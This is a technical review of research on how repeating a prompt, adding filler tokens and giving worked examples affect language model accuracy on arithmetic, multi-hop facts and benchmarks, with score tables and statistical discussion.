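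When the experimenters could begin the reply with "Answer:", the replies contained almost no reasoning, and the results agree well with the earlier ones. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0%, a gain of 11.2 points, compared with Greenblatt's 11.9. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 31.5% to 40.2%. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 didn't improve on arithmetic. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% without filler, so researchers can no longer use problems of this kind to test whether anything helps the strongest models.

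A model that gains little from filler on one task may gain much more on another. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 70.6% to 77.9% on four-digit multiplication in the same test. The older DeepSeek V3 barely improved with filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic (16.7% to 18.0%), but in *Reading Between the Dots*, where the prompts had five examples, filler roughly doubled its score on small systems of equations, from 31% to 61%. Its score on adding one recalled fact to a given number rose from 54% to 72%. On sums of two recalled facts, the net gain was only about 3 points even though about 9% of the questions went from wrong to right, so filler must also have turned many right answers wrong.

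### Chains of facts

In a multi-hop question, each lookup needs the result of the one before. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops, from Tesla to 86 and from 86 to radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. These questions involve little or no calculation, so they also test whether the gains extend beyond arithmetic.

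Greenblatt built a dataset of such questions and tried to rule out lucky successes. Always giving the most common answer scores below 5%, and the dataset avoids steps so familiar that they barely count as lookups, such as going from "17th US president" to Andrew Johnson. With examples in every prompt, filler counting to 300 had these effects:

| Model | Examples | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
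| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 46% to 60% | 18% to 34% |
| Opus 4 | 10 | 17% to 31% | 5% to 7% |

If filler changed how often Gemini reasoned, some of Gemini's gain could come from fewer disqualified answers. Opus 4's gain of 14 points on two-hop questions is cleaner evidence, since the experimenter can begin the reply with Anthropic's models. Opus 4's three-hop scores are too close to guessing to provide much evidence.

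Repeating the question worked about as well as filler here, according to Greenblatt. For some models, the best number of copies seems to be higher than on arithmetic, with accuracy still rising up to 20 copies. Accuracy also depends heavily on which facts the questions use. When Greenblatt kept only facts that seemed better known, Opus 4 with filler rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The change for Opus 4 was larger than the change from adding filler, so the size of the gains from filler and repetition is specific to this mix of questions.

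### The gain in minutes of human work

Five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by 6.0 percentage points and Sonnet 3.5's by 5.2. Relative to its starting score, Sonnet 3.5 gained more (25% against 13%).

Greenblatt tried to get around this by converting accuracy into a time horizon, the length of problem that a model solves half the time. Length is measured by how long the problem would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Among models able to use repeats, repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings, a factor of roughly 1.3, and the gain was fairly constant across those models. Opus 4.5 with five repeats solves about half of the problems that take three to four minutes. If its horizon with repeats is 3.5 minutes, its horizon with a single copy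 of the problem would be about 2.7 minutes.

These minutes are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a person, not measurements. Greenblatt thought its estimates were probably not very meaningful below half a minute, which is one reason the three weakest models are missing from this analysis. The ratio of 1.3 would still hold if the estimates were all too long by the same factor, but not if they were inflated more for hard problems than for easy ones. The ratio is best read as a sign that repetition gives a modest, similar boost to quite different models.

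### What ten examples leave for repeats to add

With ten examples already in the prompt, repeating the question still raised Opus 4.5's score by 14 points on arithmetic and 6 on competition problems. At least with models like this one, repeating such questions is worthwhile even with examples, so in practice examples don't replace repetition. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from repetition after ten examples, and we can't tell whether the examples had already supplied the gain or repetition never helps these models.

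Replacement in the stricter sense can't be tested here, because nobody measured repeats alone. Three invented pairs of zero-shot scores show how much this leaves open for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic. All of them are compatible with the measured 46.2% and 60.4%:

| Supposed a(0, 1) | Supposed a(0, 10) | Interaction | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | −15.8 | Repeats replace examples, which then add almost nothing |
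| 30% | 44% | +0.2 | Either technique gives a similar gain, and the gains add up |
| 30% | 35% | +9.2 | Repeats work mainly alongside examples and can't replace them |

The result for sums of facts resembles the 60% case. It may not carry over to arithmetic, where examples could provide information that they don't provide for sums of facts. For instance, the instruction doesn't say that // rounds down, but solved examples can make this clear. Without that rule, a model that rounds −26.8 to −26 would get the expression above wrong no matter how often the prompt repeated it.

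Baherwani and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, though they used filler instead of repeating the question. They varied the number of examples given to Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication and averaged the change in accuracy over 17 kinds of filler at each of three lengths. Depending on its length, filler added 1.6 to 3.0 points with two examples, 0.8 to 2.1 with ten, and only 0.1 to 1.4 with twenty. We'd expect this decline if examples and filler partly substitute for each other. However, the differences are small, and the three lengths probably share a baseline at each number of examples, so an error in one baseline would shift all three results together.

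The trend doesn't extend to zero examples, where the average effect of filler was between −2.3 and +0.9 points, so Qwen3 apparently needed an example or two before filler was reliably useful. Qwen3.5-397B depended on examples even more. When Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines, it scored 90.6% on the same multiplication problems with ten examples and 0.0% with none. None of the 17 kinds of filler raised the zero-shot score, so filler did not substitute for the examples. Ten examples can hardly have taught the model to multiply, so they more likely got it to answer in the required form.

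## Repeating the prompt with no examples: a broad gain and a null result

Greenblatt's mathematics tests had worked examples in every prompt, so they couldn't measure the effect of repetition alone. Two other studies used no examples and had different results. Leviathan and colleagues, at Google, wrote the whole prompt twice and found gains for all seven models they tested. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question and found no significant gain across five models.

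### Forty-seven wins and no losses

Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025 on two models each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and on DeepSeek V3. They used five public benchmarks and two tasks of their own, and they ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks in two layouts. That makes ten formats and 70 comparisons between one copy of the prompt and two:

| Format | Comparisons |
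|---|---|
| Multiple choice, question before the options | 21 |
| Multiple choice, options before the question | 21 |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) | 14 |
| Two custom tasks with lists of names | 14 |

A comparison counted as a win or a loss if McNemar's paired test gave a p-value below 0.1. Repetition won 47 comparisons and lost none, and the other 23 were ties.

A threshold of 0.1 is lenient. If repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 comparisons would still pass it, split about evenly between wins and losses. The actual result, 47 wins and no losses, is far from that. If repetition had no effect in 24 of the comparisons, we'd expect about one win and one loss by chance, so the 47 wins probably include only one or two chance results, and the absence of losses isn't surprising.

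The 70 results are not fully independent, because all seven models answered the same questions and the multiple-choice questions appear in both layouts. Any single win is also weak evidence at this threshold. A strict correction for 70 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0014, and some of the 47 wins would presumably not meet it.

Half of the comparisons used formats that favour repetition. Leviathan and colleagues designed the custom tasks to show its usefulness and expected larger gains when the options came before the question. But even if repetition won all 35 of those comparisons, it must also have won at least 12 of the other 35, which used mathematics problems or put the question first. Chance would produce about two. So the benefit extends to ordinary prompts, though possibly to only a third of them.

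### Finding the 25th name

The largest gain that Leviathan and colleagues highlight is on NameIndex, a custom task. The prompt is an unnumbered, comma-separated list of 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21.33% of these questions correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two.

With a single copy of the prompt, the question comes after the list. Under causal attention, the model's representation of "Paul Sanchez" can include the name's position but not the fact that the 25th name is wanted, so the model has to find the right position afterwards. In the second copy, every name comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can match each name's position against the request as it processes the list.

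The other custom task, MiddleMatch, has the same structure. The model gets 40 entries drawn from only ten names and must give the one that appears between two others. All seven models improved strongly on both tasks, and three copies of the prompt often worked substantially better than two. Neither task requires much knowledge or calculation, so we can't infer from a 76-point gain on NameIndex how much repetition would help with a hard problem.

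### Why the order of question and options matters

One of the multiple-choice questions asks which combination is a mixture rather than a compound, and the right option is "oxygen and nitrogen in air". If the options come first, the model processes them before the question, which would show that the topic is mixtures. A second copy of the prompt lets the model process the options again with the question already in context. If the question comes first, the model can already use it when processing the options, so a second copy has less to add.

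Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much a bad prompt order lowers accuracy in reading comprehension. They tested 21 small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. The lower score was nearly the same as with no passage. When Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points to 62.8%.

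In this case, repetition recovers a little over half of the loss that the layout caused, while moving the passage to the front recovers all of it without adding text. Some of the gain that Leviathan and colleagues found with the options first may also be recovery from a poor layout, so that gain is a poor guide to how much repetition would add to a well-ordered prompt.

### Padding and written reasoning

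Repeating a prompt also makes it longer, so Leviathan and colleagues tested whether length alone would help. They added full stops until the prompt was as long as two copies, then told the model to ignore them and answer the question above. This didn't improve accuracy.

The padding control is good evidence that length didn't cause the gains in their experiment. But filler did help some models, including a version of DeepSeek V3, when the prompt had worked examples. The results may differ because full stops are a poor filler, because extra processing couldn't help much on the Google tasks, or because DeepSeek needs examples before it can use filler. The padding control can't distinguish between these explanations.

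When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, instead of asking them not to reason, repetition won five of 28 comparisons, lost one and tied 22. If repetition had no effect, we'd expect one or two wins and as many losses, so it may still help slightly. Leviathan and colleagues expected this result because written reasoning often begins by restating the request, which gives the model a second copy anyway. Repetition could also help less because reasoning leaves fewer wrong answers to correct.

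Ok and Lee found something similar with the order of passage and question. Putting the passage last lowered the small models' scores by 14.7 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 7.5 points with it. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning reduced the drop from 11.8 points to 2.0.

### Five models that hardly changed

Shaier and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller open models (Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4) with one, three and five copies of a question. They took 500 questions each from SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages, HotPotQA, where answers combine several articles, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. They tried four layouts. Averaging their published scores over the five models and three datasets gives these changes between one copy and five:

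| Layout | What the prompt contains | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The repeated question, with no passage | +0.9 |
| Open-book | The passage, then the repeated question | −0.2 |
| Question on both sides | The repeated question before and after the passage | +0.1 |
| Paraphrases | The passage, the question and rewordings of it | −0.9 |

A Friedman test pooled all 60 combinations of model, dataset and layout. The test ranks the three repetition levels within each combination, then checks whether any level tends to rank higher. It gave a p-value of 0.70.

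The test is reasonable for finding a general benefit, but one model's gains can cancel another's losses. It also includes the paraphrases, which aren't strictly repetition and had the worst results. Without them, five copies raised scores by an average of 1.7 points for Llama, 1.1 for Phi-4 and 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered them by 0.9 for DeepSeek and 1.2 for Mistral.

The largest change was Llama's rise from 24% to 30% on closed-book HotPotQA, or from about 120 right answers to about 150. For those counts, a McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.1 no matter which individual answers changed, so Leviathan and colleagues would have recorded a win. Part of the contrast between "47 wins" and "no significant gain" therefore comes from how the two groups counted. This doesn't overturn the null result, because about six of 60 comparisons would pass that threshold by chance, and this is the most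 favourable one.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| | Leviathan and colleagues | Shaier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they repeated | The whole prompt, with options and instructions | The question only |
| Copies | 2, or 3 in a variant | 3 and 5 |
| Tasks | Multiple choice, mathematics, searching lists | Facts, with or without a passage |
| Models | Seven, from four companies | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and three smaller open models |
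| Written reasoning | Asked the models not to reason | Neither asked for it nor ruled it out in the printed prompts |
| Significance test | One per comparison | One for all results together |

The choice of models can't be the main reason the results differ. Both groups tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, and both models improved in the Google experiment. In the other experiment, DeepSeek's score with five exact copies fell by about a point in eight of nine comparisons and stayed the same in the ninth.

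Leviathan and colleagues note that the earlier null result came from repeating only the question part of the prompt. This could matter a lot when the prompt includes a passage, because the passage's tokens still can't attend to a question repeated after them. Likewise, on NameIndex, repeating "What's the 25th name?" after the list wouldn't let the tokens in the names attend to the question.

But results from two of the four layouts suggest that this is not the full explanation. In the closed-book layout, the question is the whole prompt, so repeating the question repeats everything, yet GPT-4o-mini gained only 0.3 points on average and DeepSeek lost 0.7. When the question appears both before and after the passage, the model has already seen it when it processes the passage, yet the average score was 0.7 points lower than with a single question after the passage. Greenblatt's results also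 show that repeating only the problem can be enough, at least for calculations.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. One of the Natural Questions items asks when the next Deadpool film is coming out. A model that knows the date, or has just processed a passage containing it, would gain little from reading the question again. In the open-book prompts, Shaier and colleagues also put the passage before the question because earlier work had found that order to be better, so repetition had less of a disadvantage to correct. On SQuAD, the models already scored between 90% and 99% with the passage, which left little room for improvement.

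Closed-book HotPotQA fits this account less well. Its questions often require a model to combine remembered facts, much like the multi-hop questions on which Greenblatt found gains, yet only Llama improved by more than two points. This may be because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The printed prompts contain no instruction to answer immediately, and the scoring accepted any response that contained the right answer. Alternatively, these models may be too weak to benefit from repetition, since GPT-4o and GPT-4 gained nothing from it in Greenblatt's mathematics tests.

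Neither group ran the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations. One experiment would repeat the passage along with the question on the same three datasets. Another would still repeat only the question but require an immediate short answer.

### Retests in 2026

Zero-shot prompting techniques don't have a good record of surviving retests, which is the concern of *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*. For repetition of the whole prompt, the closest independent retest is in *PARTREP*, by researchers at two universities in South Korea and Indonesia. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model than most of those in the Google study:

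| Benchmark | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| MedQA | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| SciQ | 90.3% | 92.9% |
| GSM8K | 84.2% | 87.3% |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8% | 27.3% |

The average rises from 66.9% to 68.5%, so the gain reappears, but some scores fall. The paper reports one run per score and no significance tests. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, though, so a fall of 2.2 points means about 300 fewer right answers, which is unlikely to be chance. Gemma 4 also lost 1.1 points on MMLU, and Llama 3.2 gained 0.7. The Google study didn't include MMLU, so these results don't directly contradict it, but its finding of no losses evidently doesn't extend to every model and benchmark.

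The responses could be up to 1,000 tokens long, or 3,000 on GSM8K, which left plenty of room for written reasoning. A model this small could hardly score 84% on school mathematics problems without it. If Qwen did write out its steps, repeating the prompt added 3.1 points on GSM8K even with reasoning, a setting where Leviathan and colleagues mostly found ties.

*PARTREP* also shows that a full second copy isn't always necessary. Its method appends only about 15% of the prompt's tokens, chosen because they are hard for the model to predict. This brought Qwen's average to 68.3%, almost as high as full repetition, and MMLU to 63.2% instead of 60.3%. Repeating randomly chosen tokens was much less effective on ARC-Challenge, so which tokens are repeated seems to matter more than how many.

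Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, repeated only the instruction. Seven models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions with an instruction to work through eight steps under separate headings, from listing the facts to giving a final answer. Repeating the instruction raised the share of responses that passed automatic checks on all eight steps from 90.2% to 93.2%, but accuracy stayed at 60.21%.

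A rise in accuracy would have been surprising, since the instruction wasn't helping the models find the right answer: they scored 60.9% with no copy of it at all. Lavrenko's result does suggest that a second copy can make a model follow directions more closely without making it better at the problem. The Google prompts end with a direction about the form of the answer, and doubling the prompt repeats that direction too. With a strict grader, a model could score higher by following that direction more closely, even if it were no better at solving the problems.

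### What these scores say about replacing examples

The prompts that Leviathan and colleagues print contain no worked examples. The multiple-choice prompt has a question, four options and an instruction to reply with one letter in a set format. The prompts for the list tasks have only the list and the question. The study doesn't report a few-shot condition for any task, so it measures a(0, 1) and a(0, 2) but no score with examples.

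GPT-4o gained from repetition without examples in Google's tests, but not with ten examples in Greenblatt's mathematics tests. This would fit if the examples had already supplied the gain. However, the different tasks could also explain the whole pattern, because Google's gains for GPT-4o include searching lists of names, which is quite unlike Greenblatt's problems.

Adding examples to the Google tasks would also need care, because every NameIndex question asks for the 25th of 50 names. After ten solved lists, a model could infer before reading the final list that it would need the 25th name again. Examples might then raise accuracy as much as repetition does, just by revealing the question in advance. An experimenter could prevent this by asking for a different position each time.

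Ok and Lee did measure both techniques on the same questions. With the passage last, the 21 models averaged 54.5% with the plain prompt, 57.6% with five worked examples and 62.8% with the options repeated. On average, examples helped less than half as much as repetition. The effect of five examples on individual models ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 11.1, so examples may have been the better choice for some models.

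This comparison favours repetition in two ways. The layout has a specific fault that repeating the options is meant to fix. Ok and Lee also scored each model by which of the four option letters it assigned the highest probability to. Formatting errors therefore couldn't lower a model's score, so examples couldn't improve it by teaching the format.

No experiment combined few-shot examples with repeated options. Using five examples and repeated options together would score about 65.9% if the gains added up, or 62.8% if examples were redundant after repetition. The four test sets contain about 6,600 questions in total, enough to detect a three-point difference.

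## Restating the question, with and without worked examples

The Google prompts had no worked examples, and Greenblatt's mathematics prompts always had them. Two studies from 2023 tested restating the question both with and without worked examples, so they report all four scores needed to judge whether one technique can replace the other. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) puts the question in the prompt twice. *EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) has the model write the question out again before answering. The scores are mainly of historical interest because the OpenAI models in these four-way comparisons (davinci-003, code-davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) are long superseded, but few later experiments have varied both techniques on the same questions.

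### Who writes the second copy

In the Re-reading method, the prompt gives the question, then "Read the question again:" and the question once more. When Xu and colleagues added worked examples, they repeated each example's question too.

EchoPrompt has the model write the second copy of the question. Without examples or CoT, EchoPrompt adds "Let's repeat the question" and an opening quotation mark to the prompt. The model copies the question and ends the copy with a closing quotation mark. A second prompt, "Therefore, the answer is", then elicits the result. With examples, every example answer starts with a restatement of the question, which the model imitates. Some restatements are exact copies and others are rewordings, such as one long sentence beginning "Given that".

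EchoPrompt therefore adds generated text as well as repetition. Even without CoT, the model writes a restatement before its answer, which Greenblatt's rules wouldn't allow. The extra writing could help by itself, or do harm if the model leaves out a detail. To check this, Mekala and colleagues also supplied the restatement in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, code-davinci-002 scored 63.5% when it wrote the copy itself and 63.4% when the copy was supplied. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the scores were 77.6% and 76.3%. Whether the model writes the copy itself therefore seems to matter little, though these prompts all had examples and CoT.

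Including the question twice mattered more than how it was worded. On SVAMP, with examples but no chain-of-thought, accuracy was 69.8% with the original question alone. Adding an exact copy raised this to 75.8%, and adding a rewording raised it to between 75.0% and 76.6%, depending on the style. When a rewording replaced the original question, accuracy was at most 71.8%.

### The four scores without chain of thought

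Both studies used MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems with several steps. In one, Robin bakes 42 cupcakes, sells 22 and bakes 39 more, and the model must say how many there are now. The table shows accuracy on this set, plus one result from SVAMP, in per cent:

| Method and model | Task | Plain | Examples | Restated | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading, davinci-003 | MultiArith | 31.3 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 46.0 | −3.7 |
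| EchoPrompt, code-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 31.0 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 53.8 | −7.7 |
| EchoPrompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo | MultiArith | 76.5 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 90.5 | −0.1 |
| EchoPrompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo | SVAMP | 51.9 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 78.4 | −21.8 |

The Re-reading prompt allowed reasoning, but davinci-003 evidently did little, since it scored 19.5% on GSM8K with this prompt and 59.0% when told to think step by step.

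In the first two rows, restating the question without examples scores about four points higher than giving examples without restatement. Restatement can therefore replace the examples, but they can't replace it, because they provide only two thirds to three quarters of its gain. When examples are present, the gain from restatement falls from 11.0 to 7.3 points for davinci-003 and from 17.5 to 9.8 for code-davinci-002. The gain also falls when measured in odds, so a ceiling isn't the cause. With 600 problems, though, the standard error of each drop is about 4 points if we treat the four scores as independent. The drop for davinci-003 could easily be chance, and the one for code-davinci-002 is borderline.

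For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MultiArith, restating the question adds about 7 points with or without examples, so the gains are independent. On SVAMP, restatement or examples alone raise the score from 52% to 76%, and using both adds only two more points. That interaction is almost eight standard errors from zero. The SVAMP result resembles Greenblatt's for Opus 4.5, except that here we also know the score with examples alone.

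The plain SVAMP score is suspiciously low, however, since the older code-davinci-002 scored 66.8% with the same kind of prompt. Mekala and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave descriptive answers on reading tasks, which made the result hard to extract. If this also happened on SVAMP, examples and restatement may both have corrected this formatting problem, and we would learn little about whether they help with the arithmetic.

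Across other tasks, restating the question usually helps less when examples are present, but not always. Xu and colleagues tested davinci-003 on seven arithmetic sets, and the average gain from restatement fell from 3.8 points without examples to 2.5 with them. On SVAMP, however, it grew from 3.3 to 4.5. Repeating the question without examples scored higher than using examples alone on all seven sets. This supports replacing examples with repetition only on the three sets where examples improved on the plain prompt. On the other four, examples lowered the score, so there was no gain to replace.

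EchoPrompt found a more consistent pattern. Without examples, restating the question raised code-davinci-002's score by more than a point on ten of 15 tasks, and on all ten the gain was smaller with examples. We should expect some shrinkage when we select tasks for their large zero-shot gains, because some of those gains will have been luck, but this is unlikely to explain the largest differences. On questions about passages of census figures, examples alone raised accuracy from 45.9% to 56.8%, while restatement alone raised it to 66.3%. With both, accuracy was 65.9%, so adding examples to restatement didn't help.

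Restating the question can fail completely as a substitute for worked examples. In one task, the model reads that a coin starts heads up and that various people flip it or don't, then says whether it is still heads up. With the plain prompt, code-davinci-002 was right 47.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. Accuracy was 47.2% when the question was restated and 99.6% with worked examples.

### The four scores with chain of thought

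When the models wrote out their reasoning, examples alone brought both davinci models to about 96% on MultiArith, which left little room for restatement to help. GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, is a better test:

| Method and model | Plain | Examples | Restated | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading, davinci-003 | 58.98 | 56.63 | 61.64 | 60.12 | +0.8 |
| EchoPrompt, code-davinci-002 | 49.3 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 63.5 | +0.6 |

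Here the gain from restatement rises from 2.7 to 3.5 points in the first row and from 1.8 to 2.4 in the second. Each interaction has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the data are compatible with no interaction or with a moderate one in either direction.

Restating the question is also worse at replacing examples with CoT. For code-davinci-002, examples added about 12 points and restating the question added about two. For davinci-003, examples lowered the GSM8K score but raised scores on four of the other arithmetic sets. Restating the question matched the examples on only one of those four, whereas without CoT it matched them wherever they helped. One likely reason is that the examples in a CoT prompt contain worked reasoning as well as answers.

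The EchoPrompt row depends heavily on wording. Its zero-shot score comes from the instruction "Let's reiterate the question and also think step by step." With "repeat" instead of "reiterate", accuracy was 44.6%, lower than without any restatement, and the interaction would be +7.1. Testing only "repeat" would have suggested that restatement hurts without examples and helps with them.

Further repetition didn't help these models either. Xu and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined. In Mekala and colleagues' tests with examples and CoT, the GSM8K score was 63.5% with one restatement and 59.8% with three, slightly below the score with none. The model sometimes kept restating the question instead of solving it.

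A likely cause is that several copies in a row lead the model to predict another. Xu and colleagues measured how probable different continuations were for the open model Llama 2. As the number of copies rose, the question itself became a more likely continuation. The right answer became less likely, except at two copies. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, Opus 4.5 did no worse even with 40 copies. It is a far stronger model, and it had to reply immediately with a number, so it could not repeat the question.

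### Models that restate the question unprompted

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, often restate the question without being told to. A typical restatement begins "Okay, let me see. The problem is asking for" and continues with the details of the problem. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) call this an "Echo of Prompt" in *Echoes as Anchors*. They trained a small classifier to detect these echoes and found them in 71–86% of the reasoning traces that three open models produced on GSM8K.

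One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, correctly answered 63.8% of the 985 problems where it restated the question and 57.2% of the 334 where it didn't. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that restating helps.

Their intervention is better evidence. They took problems that a model had got wrong, cut an echo-free reasoning trace off halfway, and let the model continue in one of two ways. Either it simply carried on, or it carried on after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". These are the percentages of problems it then got right:

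| Model | Simply continued | After the inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained to reason | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The comparison is fair in that both versions start from the same half-finished trace. But the inserted phrase only prompts the model to return to the question, without containing it, and may also suggest that something has gone wrong. Without a control phrase such as "now I need to check my work:", we can't tell how much of the gain comes from restating the question. The test also used only failed attempts, so it can't show how often the same interruption would lead the model to a wrong answer when it would otherwise have reached the right one.

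Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on worked solutions that opened with a restatement of the question, and on the same solutions with the restatement removed. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K with restatements and 90.8% without, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with them and 90.3% without. But the DeepSeek model did worse with restatements under strict scoring (78.2% against 80.5%) and about the same under flexible scoring. The restatements made the solutions about 29% longer on average, so the extra length could account for some of the gain in the Qwen models.

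*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports the opposite correlation for DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics problems embedded in prompts of about 64,000 tokens. Traces that copied more of the prompt were less often correct, even among problems needing the same number of steps. The two findings are compatible, because a short restatement at the start of a school mathematics problem is very different from copying long stretches of a huge prompt. Both are correlations, and a model that is already struggling with a problem may copy more as a result.

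### What a repeat adds when the model can reason

The high rate of unprompted restatement supports Leviathan and colleagues' explanation for their small gains with step-by-step reasoning, which is that the model makes its own second copy of the question. It also changes what the four-cell comparison measures, because the score for r = 1 already includes the benefit of the model's own restatement. Repetition may therefore help the model even if r = 2 adds only a small gain.

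Images can test this explanation, because a model can copy a question into its written reasoning but can't copy a picture. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated questions and images for models that accept both. The gain from repeating only the question shrank when the models were allowed to reason, while the gain from repeating the image along with the question stayed about the same. With reasoning, repeating only the question added an average of 0.3 points for nine open models grouped into three families, and repeating the image and the question added 0.8. This fits the idea that repeating the text helps less when a model can reason because the model already copies the question into its reasoning.

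The redundancy is only partial. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 369 questions about dates, such as working out today's date from yesterday's. Repeating the question raised its accuracy by 8.7 points both with an instruction to think step by step (from 70.7% to 79.4%) and without one. On GSM8K, where it already scored about 93%, the gain was under a point in both cases.

In the EchoPrompt experiments, code-davinci-002 learned from its worked examples to restate the question. A reasoning model usually restates the question, but it might learn to stop if its examples contain no restatements. Adding examples would then remove a copy of the question, so repeating the question in the prompt could help more with examples than without them. None of these studies tested a reasoning model with all four prompts, so whether this happens is unknown.

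## What worked examples supply that a repeated question may not

A worked example gives a model several kinds of information. One that asks for the sum of silicon's atomic number and Byron's age at death, and answers 50, shows the answer format (a bare number), the kind of question to expect (a sum of two remembered facts) and the rule for getting the answer (addition). It also shows that the model should answer immediately, because no working comes before the 50. A repeated question contains no answer, so whether it can replace examples should depend on which of these four things the model is missing.

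### The random-label experiments

In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues proposed few-shot prompting as a way for a model to learn a new task from the prompt, with no change to its weights. A year later, Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples are unnecessary because they only help a model locate a task it has already learned in training. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested how much the answers in the examples matter in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022).

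"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six language models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 datasets (six for the largest models). In every dataset, the model chooses from a set of possible answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either the correct labels or labels picked at random from the possible answers. For nearly all models, random labels lowered the score by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, so most of the benefit of the examples remained.

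When labels are chosen at random from two options, about half will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple choice, the open model GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from examples. On classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

They then changed other parts of the examples, to find out where the gain came from:

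| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the task's own inputs | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model picks the most probable label |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | No better overall than having no examples |

So these models benefited from seeing typical inputs, the permitted labels, and the two paired together. They could already tell a positive review from a negative one.

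Unlabelled inputs are the closest match to repetition because they give the model more questions of the right kind but no answers, and they didn't help. So if repeating a question raises accuracy, it probably does more than show the model what the questions look like. The comparison is loose, since the 16 inputs were all different and the models were much weaker than those that gained from repetition in Greenblatt's tests.

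The scoring also hid one benefit of examples. The model had to choose among the permitted labels even without examples, so it could not lose marks for replying with a sentence. On a test that grades free text, examples can help by preventing such replies, as they apparently did for Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication.

### Rules the model does not already know

Later work narrowed the finding. Min and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversed labels lower classification scores substantially, and Rong (2021), who observed that models may rely more on correct labels in artificial tasks. Min and colleagues' own averages also combine widely different results across datasets. On a set of financial sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

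When examples include written reasoning, the harm from an error depends on the kind of error. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found that pairing a question with the reasoning from a different question significantly hurt performance, while wrong equations hurt it much less.

Correct labels should matter most when the model can't work out the rule from the question. Suppose a task sorts messages into 50 equally common categories, each with an arbitrary code that the instruction doesn't list. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal any of the codes, so the model can give a category's code only if the prompt includes an example from that category. Ten random examples would cover about 18% of the categories, 100 would cover 87%, and 300 would cover 99.8%.

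This is an argument for many-shot prompting, which uses dozens or hundreds of examples. It also suggests why Min and colleagues saw little improvement beyond eight examples. They suspected that more examples mainly help teach the rule, whereas a model can pick up the format and the labels from a few.

More examples are not always better, even for a model that can handle them. According to *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025), a 2024 study of many-shot prompting by Agarwal and colleagues found that the best number of examples was often below the maximum. In the 2025 paper's own tests on chains of causal reasoning, accuracy peaked at a single example. The paper attributes this to further examples making the prompts less like the training data.

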